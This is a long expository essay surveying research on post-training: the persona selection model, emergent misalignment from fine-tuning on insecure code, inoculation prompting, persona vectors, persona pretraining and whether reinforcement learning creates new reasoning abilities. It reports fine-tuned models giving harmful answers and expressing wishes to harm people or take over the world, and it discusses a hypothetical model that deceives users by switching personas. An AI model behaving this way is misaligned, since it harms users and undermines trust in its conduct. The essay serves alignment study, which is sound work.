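Korbak and colleagues also mention that, during training, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Their account doesn't yet explain this pattern. If rewards under the starting model follow a bell curve, the formula implies the same relationship across a series of fully trained models with different values of β, but the measurements come from successive stages of training.

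The most important gap is that the formula does not predict how the model will reply to prompts outside training. It applies to one prompt at a time, and the reward and penalty are computed only on training prompts. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, training on some prompts changes the replies to others. Predicting those changes requires a theory of how models generalize. Fine-tuning on example conversations requires one too, because it usually has no reward and only lowers the ordinary loss on the examples.

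### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose such a theory in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on the website of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They credit the underlying idea to Andreas, janus and others. They claim that a language model learns during pre-training to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. In their account, post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

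To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that reply to that request. In symbols, with s for a persona and yᵢ for the reply to request xᵢ,

p(s | examples) ∝ p(s) · ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, s)

This is the formula for genre weights with training examples in place of the prefix.

Some of the evidence comes from odd behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the human craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Probably no one trained the models to describe themselves this way, but the descriptions make sense if the Assistant is built from personas that are mostly human.

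Other evidence comes from a model trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but shown no German replies. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model responded in German. It had apparently used the statement about Pangolin to predict how Pangolin would speak.

Marks and colleagues also cite research on models' internal activations. In GPT-4o, a pattern of activity that strengthens when fine-tuning makes the model misbehave also occurs when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing or suppressing this pattern changes how often the model misbehaves. However, Marks and colleagues warn that representations carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias this kind of research in favor of their theory.

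### Insecure code and harmful answers

The best-known evidence is an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on coding requests paired with replies that contained security flaws without mentioning them. In one training example, a program should accept only web addresses that belong to the user's company. The search pattern in the reply contains an unescaped dot, which matches any character, so the program also accepts an address like evil-mycompany.com.

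The fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, and some expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for interesting behavior, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate of how widespread the change was.

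Two controls help to explain the result. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect didn't appear when the training replies contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose. In the second control, the model still learned to write flawed code, so learning to write it can't be enough to cause the harmful answers.

According to the persona account, the request changes what the code implies about its writer. The numbers in the table are made up, and the last column assumes that all three kinds of writer are equally likely to include a flaw when asked.

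| Writer | Prior | Chance of an unrequested flaw | Weight after one unrequested flaw | Weight after five | Weight after five requested flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Careless | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.20 | under 0.01 | 0.80 |

When the user hasn't asked for flaws, one flawed reply mostly suggests a careless writer, but five in a row suggest a malicious one. Flaws the user asked for are not evidence about the writer's character, because any helpful programmer would supply them.

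In the online discussion of the essay, one critic objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who know little about security, so a model that learned to write insecure code and stayed harmless would also have seemed to confirm the theory. The table shows why this objection isn't decisive. Careless programmers outnumber malicious ones, but they don't put a flaw in every reply, whereas every training example contained one. The critic is right, though, that predictions would be better evidence than explanations made afterwards.

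The theory also doesn't predict how often the model gives misaligned answers. After thousands of flawed replies, ideal updating would put almost all the probability on the malicious writer, yet only 6% of answers to the 48 questions were misaligned. Either fine-tuning moves the weights much less than Bayes' rule requires, or a malicious writer would hide the malice most of the time.

### Asking for the bad behavior during training

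Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, use the same principle to control what a model learns. They put an instruction asking for an unwanted trait above each training example, then remove the instruction when they test the model. In one case, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math problems whose answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with "You always speak in Spanish" above each example, the model answered new prompts in English, but often still in capitals.

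The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code, and the model still learned to write such code. An instruction describing a model whose code often has a subtle error also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention the error did not. The evil instruction also worked for training on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these tastes had caused some misalignment too, which is hard to explain if a model simply generalizes from harmful examples to harmful behavior.

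Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training replies less surprising. If it raises the probability of a flawed line from 0.01 to 0.5, the loss on that line falls from 4.6 to 0.69 nats, so changing how the model behaves in general can reduce the loss by less. They tested this by teaching a small model that a character called Alice answers in capitals and one called Bob in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked after the model had learned them but not before. This explanation doesn't require personas, but it fits well with them, since a flaw is unsurprising from someone the prompt has already described as malicious.

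Neither the instruction nor an educational request removes the misalignment completely. Tan and colleagues found that prompts such as "You write insecure code" could still get broadly misaligned answers from a model trained with the instruction, and saw similar patterns in models trained on educational requests. Someone who tested these models only with ordinary prompts would conclude that they were safe.

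### Overtraining, erosion and distance

Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment is far from universal. They fine-tuned one version of each of 12 open models on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the two versions completed 240 neutral sentence openings. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each with over 200 billion parameters, became clearly more misaligned in both training runs. Three others did in one run. GPT-4o also became more misaligned, by 13 percentage points on the researchers' own test and 23 on a test of deception.

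The researchers attribute the misalignment to training for too long. The models that became misaligned had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task by the last saved checkpoint without significant misalignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint came after 8 of 40 steps, or about 1,000 examples. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning updates persona weights efficiently, because five examples were enough in the table above. It is weaker evidence against a slower process of the same kind. The researchers also generated only 720 completions per model, so they could have missed a small early rise in misalignment.

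The title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests a different explanation, in which narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein report one finding that supports it, which is that models with better initial scores fell further. But two of the three models that became misaligned in one run were base models, which had no post-training to erode. Erosion also doesn't explain why secure code did less damage than insecure code.

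In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to the persona account. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations on each prompt were from its average activations on the fine-tuning prompts. The nearer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's reply tended to be. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. These correlations are between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance predicts individual replies less well.

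Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuned models with models that were only told to be evil. Across four models, the average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code and −0.08 with an evil prompt. They conclude from this that fine-tuning doesn't produce a general evil persona. The −0.08 average is misleading because it combines −0.66 for one model, +0.69 for another, and two negative values closer to zero. In the model with −0.66, the evil prompt produced almost the same pattern as fine-tuning. Still, the fine-tuned models clearly didn't turn equally evil everywhere.

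The persona selection model can accommodate this, because post-training leaves a distribution over personas, and the conversation then changes their weights. A persona learned from coding requests could have more weight in conversations that resemble them. But the theory didn't predict the relation with distance, and it gives no rule for how fast the weight should fall.

The distance between the training data and the test questions can predict where misalignment will show up, but it doesn't explain why insecure code causes misalignment and secure code doesn't, since the requests in the two datasets are very similar. The format of the data also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Distance can explain the fall for medical advice, because code is further from the test questions. But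 rewriting insecure code as advice should have moved it closer to them, and the rate apparently fell there too.

### Persona directions early in pre-training

The first claim of the persona selection model is that personas exist in the network before post-training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for them in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public saved copies from throughout its pre-training. At each stage, they had the model continue descriptions of, for example, a character who intends harm and a harmless one. They averaged the model's activations over each set of continuations and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes should make the writing more evil.

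The first directions that worked appeared after 0.22% of pre-training. This may overstate how long they take to form, because the method needs a model that can already write coherently. Not every trait's direction appeared so soon, and the one for humor had barely emerged by the end. Directions from early in pre-training could also steer the finished assistant, even though their cosine similarity to the final base-model directions was only about 0.3 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results.

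These findings are good evidence that post-training reuses traits from pre-training, at least for the traits tested. They don't show that the assistant's ordinary behavior depends on these directions, because the researchers chose how hard to push along them instead of matching a given change in persona weight. It is also unclear how much of a persona such a direction contains. An early direction for evil might mostly capture hostile wording, without the beliefs and goals that would make up a character.

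### How much the character explains

Some assistant behavior doesn't look like any character's. Assistants that can do advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was, answered no, then apologized and said yes. Marks and colleagues compare such cases to a novelist getting a fact wrong in a character's dialogue. In their view, the model attempts to portray a knowledgeable assistant and fails. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction, because almost any strange reply could count as a failed portrayal.

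A post-trained model can also stop portraying the Assistant. Given the request "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file. A base model would behave the same way, which suggests that much of the original distribution survives post-training.

Another test gave a different result. The prompt was a user's message announcing a coin flip to choose between a probability puzzle (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). Asked to continue the user's sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

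Marks and colleagues treat this as evidence that the post-trained model no longer just predicts text. Whether it conflicts with the reward formula depends on which text training takes as given. If the formula applied to whole conversations, and those that began with heads earned one more point of reward, a fair coin would come up heads 98% of the time at β = 0.25. But post-training normally trains only the assistant's replies and takes the user's words as given. The bias towards heads is therefore another case of training affecting text it didn't cover.

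Marks and colleagues leave open how completely the Assistant's traits explain an AI product. At one extreme, the network could have alien goals of its own and play the Assistant only when doing so serves those goals. At the other, it could work like an operating system that runs a simulation, with any goals belonging to the simulated characters.

They also describe a possibility between the two, in which a simple mechanism chooses among characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who lies, or switch to one whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the user is deceived although no character has lied, so studying the characters' honesty wouldn't reveal the deception.

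Marks and colleagues expect much larger amounts of post-training to leave more room for goals that don't come from any persona. Their impression, which they did not measure, is that the theory did not become less useful during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially. They also reject the strictest version of the theory, in which fine-tuning is only conditioning, as somewhat too strong. Researchers have found a few internal features that exist only after post-training, under 1% of the total in one study, and many of these relate to refusals and other typical assistant behavior.

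### Putting the assistant into the pre-training text

If the assistant inherits its traits from personas in the corpus, developers could write a better persona into the corpus. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this with models of up to 3 billion parameters in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). They began with a constitution, a document setting out the values they wanted the assistant to have. Another language model then read part of a training document and wrote a short first-person comment on it that followed the constitution. A special assistant marker introduced each comment, much as a source label introduces a document.

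The researchers added comments to about 10% of the documents, half of them harmful and half benign by token count. The comments made up 0.55% of the 500 billion training tokens. One model was trained on them throughout pre-training, and another was trained on the same comments only near the end. The researchers then trained all the models on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant expressed the same values after the same marker.

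The model that saw the comments throughout training followed the constitution better and chose fewer harmful options in moral dilemmas that neither stage of training had targeted. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the model that saw the comments late ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models that never saw them. Seeing the comments late in training was enough to make a model resist attempts to trick it into harmful replies, and worked better for this than seeing them throughout.

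The mixture formula can't explain why the timing mattered, because a genre's prior depends on its share of the corpus, not on when the model trains on it. The advantage must come from how networks learn. Perhaps a persona present from the start shapes the representations that form around it, but the comparison doesn't test this.

The benefits also depended on the later conversations, and shrank when Minder and colleagues replaced the assistant's replies with the original ones from public datasets. Apparently, post-training still had to connect the persona in the corpus to the assistant.

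The advantage of early comments over late ones in the dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points for the 3-billion-parameter model. Two models that differ in both size and training data are a weak basis for predicting the effect in a model hundreds of times larger. The dilemma scores also come from the probabilities of two written options, which may not match what a model would do when acting on its own. The main post-training consisted only of example conversations, so the results don't show whether the persona would persist through the long reinforcement learning now used for leading assistants.

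## Repeated sampling from base models on hard problems

Many researchers suspect that reinforcement learning teaches a model few new abilities and mainly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already write. The formula for training with a KL penalty supports this view, since it only reweights replies that already had some probability. If they are right, enough samples from the base model should include a solution to any problem the trained model can solve.

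The dispute is mostly about training with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks them against a known answer or a set of tests, and training makes the solutions that passed more likely.

### At least one success in k samples

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample independently has probability p of being correct, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

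pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will solve it at least once in 256 tries about 92% of the time. Someone still has to recognise the two or three correct solutions. Researchers can do this because they already have the answer or the tests, but a user who needs the answer often can't, and a majority vote will probably pick a common wrong answer.

Researchers average pass@k over all the problems in a benchmark, so one model can score lower than another at k = 1 but higher at k = 256. Suppose a base model solves each problem in 5% of its samples. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the success rate to 50% on three-fifths of the problems and lowers it to 0.01% on the rest, pass@1 rises to 30% but pass@256 falls to 61%.

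Drawing exactly k samples per problem gives a noisy estimate. The usual method, which comes from the Codex paper, draws n samples, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n are all wrong. With one correct sample out of four and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs are all wrong, so the estimate is 50%. Putting p = 1/4 into the first formula would give 44%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

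### Where base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after this kind of training. For mathematics, it uses LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and six test sets ranging from school word problems to AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. It also covers coding and questions about images, but the starting models for those tests had already had some post-training.

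The trained models were ahead with a single sample. As the number of samples, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva test set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Both versions got the same prompt with no solved examples, and without them the base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical replies. Part of their deficit at k = 1 may therefore come from the prompt not showing what kind of reply should follow.

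Another experiment tracked Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of hard mathematics problems. The table gives its scores on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set.

| Training | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
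| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the trained model was less than a point behind the base model at k = 256 on Omni-MATH, or about seven problems, and slightly ahead on MATH500. Of the five other training algorithms Yue and colleagues tried, three slightly beat the base model at k = 256 on Omni-MATH, and all five did on MATH500. The clear loss came with longer training, which lowered pass@256 by five points by step 450. These results better support the claim that base models catch up with trained models than the claim that they always overtake them.

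A correct final answer may be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the correct answer to a problem about 64% of the time in 1,024 tries, the number of samples Yue and colleagues drew for AIME. They therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

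One of their published examples shows that this judgement isn't always easy. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model's method is sound, but it gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 when it adds the four ownership totals, and 805 instead of 905 when it adds the two deductions. The errors cancel, so it gets the right answer, 73.

The two models mostly solved the same problems. On AIME 2024, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues go further and claim that all the trained model's reasoning paths are already present in the base model's distribution. Their evidence is that the base model assigns low perplexity to the trained model's solutions, based on 16 solutions to each of two problems.

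This is weak evidence, because perplexity averages over tokens and can hide a single improbable step. In a 1,000-token solution, one token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds only 0.009 nats to the average loss, but the base model would sample that token about once in every 10,000 times it reached that point.

By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, scored well above the base model at every k tested. This is probably because the teacher supplies solutions that the student might never have sampled.

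### Sampling from a power of the distribution

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, it should be possible to sharpen that distribution directly. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sample whole texts with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the base model's probability of text x and α is greater than 1. This shifts probability from less likely texts to the most likely ones.

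Since p(x)^α = p(x) · exp((α − 1) · log p(x)), ideal training with a KL penalty would also produce the distribution proportional to p(x)^α if the reward were the text's own log probability. Sampling from this distribution uses no information about which answers are right, so it can help only where probable solutions tend to be correct. On a question that invites a popular misconception, it may well make the misconception more likely.

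A low temperature doesn't do the same thing. In the earlier example, guessing led to three continuations with probability 0.2 each, and planning led to one with probability 0.4. Raising the probabilities of whole texts to the power α = 2 favours planning (57%), while sampling each token at a temperature of one half favours guessing (69%).

Nobody can add up p(x)^α over all possible texts, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios. It takes a draft x, picks a random position, and has the model rewrite everything from there on to produce a new draft x′. It accepts the new draft with probability

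min{ 1, [ p(x′)^α · q(x | x′) ] / [ p(x)^α · q(x′ | x) ] }

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current draft is x. Suppose that the base model rewrites the whole text each time in the example of guessing and planning. Then q(x′ | x) is just p(x′), and with α = 2 the ratio reduces to p(x′) / p(x). The algorithm always accepts a move from one of the guesses to the planned text, and accepts the reverse move half the time. After enough rounds, it will be at the planned text 57% of the time, as it should be.

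In their experiments, Karan and Du extend the text by 192 tokens at a time, attempt ten rewrites after each extension, and set α = 4. For a solution of T tokens, with blocks of B tokens and N attempts per block, the method generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Their MATH500 solutions averaged 679 tokens, which gives a factor of 8.84.

The table lists some of their results as the percentage of problems solved with one final answer each. HumanEval is the set of Python exercises used to test Codex, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions. The last column gives the results for reinforcement learning on problems from the MATH dataset.

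| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

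Power sampling got close to reinforcement learning on MATH500 without training the model or checking its answers. But for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a low temperature alone, which takes less compute, provided 19 of the 25 points gained. The HumanEval comparisons also need care, because the test has only 164 problems, so a lead of 3.6 points is about six problems, and because reinforcement learning on mathematics had made the Phi model worse at coding.

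The method has already become faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) builds the text one token at a time while keeping several candidates, and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead concentrates the rewrites at points where the next token is most uncertain, since rewriting from a predictable point usually changes nothing.

### Harder problems and borrowed tokens

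Power sampling has done less well on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried it on AIME with Qwen3-4B-Base. Power sampling solved 9.6% of the 2024 problems and 13.8% of the 2025 ones, compared with 10.0% and 9.6% for ordinary sampling and about 23% on both after reinforcement learning. This may be partly because the sampler handles long solutions badly. It raised the share of replies with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, so an exact sample from the power distribution might score higher.

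Zhang and colleagues then looked for the smallest change to the base model's output that would reproduce the gain. At each step, they compared the base model's most likely next token with the trained model's. Where the two differed, they inserted the trained model's token; otherwise, they sampled from the base model. These insertions made up about 4% of the tokens and raised the success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

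The first word accounted for some of this. The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its success rate to 13.2%. This is a simple case of steering by prefix, although the size of the effect is uncertain, since "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%. The later tokens mattered more and were harder to imitate. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" into the base model's solutions lowered the success rate to 4.5%.

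Whether the base model already contained the solutions depends on whether "solution" means a particular text or any text that solves the problem. Pass@k measures the second. Mixed solutions average about 6,200 tokens, of which around 250 are borrowed. The base model prefers a different token at each of these points, so it would choose the borrowed one at most half the time and would practically never make the same 250 choices by itself. However, most of the borrowed tokens only change the wording, and the base model could presumably solve many of the problems in other words.

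On that measure, the base model (61.6%) and the trained model (61.4%) tied at k = 256, while the mixture of the two reached 67.5%. Only the mixture's lead over the trained model is statistically clear. The result still shows that the trained model's choices can be more useful than its own pass@256 suggests, because that score also reflects how repetitive its solutions have become.

### Solutions that the base model did not reach

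Reinforcement learning has trouble with the hardest problems for a simple reason. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of solutions to each problem and gives solution i the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training then makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every solution in the group fails, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight solutions will contain no successes 92% of the time. Meanwhile, training on other problems may lower that 1%.

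Several groups nevertheless report that training lets models reach solutions beyond the base model's reach. The best-known result is from ProRL, a 2025 project in which Liu, Diao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for longer. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the range of solutions kept expanding on some difficult coding tasks and some tasks unlike the training data, but plateaued on others. Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall as training went on, so the effect of longer training seems to depend on the tasks and the method.

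Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, looked at individual problems instead of the average. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable during ordinary training, but more went from solvable to unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. The researchers then trained only on problems with no successes in eight tries, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult test sets. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from such problems, but their method gives each wrong solution a reward of −1, which makes the sampled errors less likely and leaves more probability for other outputs.

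Such gains have to exceed sampling noise. If the base model solves a problem in 0.3% of tries, it has a 46% chance of failing all 256 tries. Another 256 tries, with no training in between, would then have a 54% chance of solving the problem at least once. Chen and colleagues analyse this noise, but the net gains from their full method are modest. Pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 problems to 19, and on three larger test sets it rose by at most 0.4 points.

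Cai and colleagues report much larger gains when the model also learns from a teacher's solutions. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 tries, trained it on the teacher's solutions, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, the base versions left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 tries each. The trained versions solved 226 of these and failed on 38 that the base versions had solved. Noise alone would produce about as many losses as gains, so this is good evidence that the training expanded what the models could solve. But the teacher's solutions may have supplied the new methods, as in Yue and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-R1, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would have the same effect.

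For comparison, Cai and colleagues also trained the models without a teacher. Pass@256 changed by an average of −0.5 points, but some individual scores changed much more, in both directions. Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH500. Qwen3-8B's starting score is suspiciously low, since Zhang and colleagues measured 68.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base on four years of AIME problems. The test conditions may partly explain the low score, and training may have fixed something like the format or length of the answers. The gain may therefore be weaker evidence against Yue and colleagues than it appears.

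The two sides may also mean different things by a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training a model on small steps it can already do lets it construct long solutions that were absent before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 tries. If training raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem 35% of the time. One side can then correctly say that training only sharpened ten existing skills, and the other that the model can now solve a problem that was out of reach.

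Studies of the networks' internals haven't settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose association with reasoning rose from near zero early in training to clearly positive by the end. It presents them as abilities that training built from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the final output distribution and leaves the network's internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. These findings are compatible, since a network could gain a few features while keeping its representations of errors. The 13 features may also have existed all along without affecting reasoning at first.

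The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a middle position as the current consensus, in which reinforcement learning strengthens existing behaviour on problems the base model sometimes solves and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. That fits most of the results described here, though the experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters and mainly tested mathematics. Leading models are far larger and receive much more reinforcement learning.

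### How many samples should count

A language model could eventually produce any text, so the claim that a solution was already possible before training doesn't rule anything out. For the same reason, the theorem that training can't make a reply possible if its probability was zero beforehand puts almost no limit on what training can achieve.

In practice, the usual sampling settings make some texts impossible. Yue, Zhang, Chen and their colleagues all sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and at each step kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Suppose a solution depends on a token with probability 0.01, and two alternatives have 0.60 and 0.39. The software will always discard the token, so the solution will never appear, however many samples are drawn. If training then raises the token's probability to 0.10, the solution will look like a new ability, although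 the base model would have chosen that token about once in 100 tries without the cutoff.

The sceptics' claim can be tested once the number of samples and the settings are fixed. If a model fails k times in a row, its success rate is below about 3/k with 95% confidence. That limit is 1.2% after 256 failures and 0.3% after 1,024. For example, the claim could be that whenever the trained model solves a problem at least half the time, the base model solves it at least once in 1,024 tries. Repeatable exceptions, with valid reasoning and no help from a teacher, would count against it.

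The right number also depends on what the samples are for. A programmer with good automatic tests might be able to run 1,000 attempts at an important function, and for that programmer the base model can write it. For the ten-step problem above, a 95% chance of at least one success would take about 500,000 attempts, or half a billion tokens at 1,000 tokens per attempt. A trained model with a 35% success rate would need seven attempts for the same chance.
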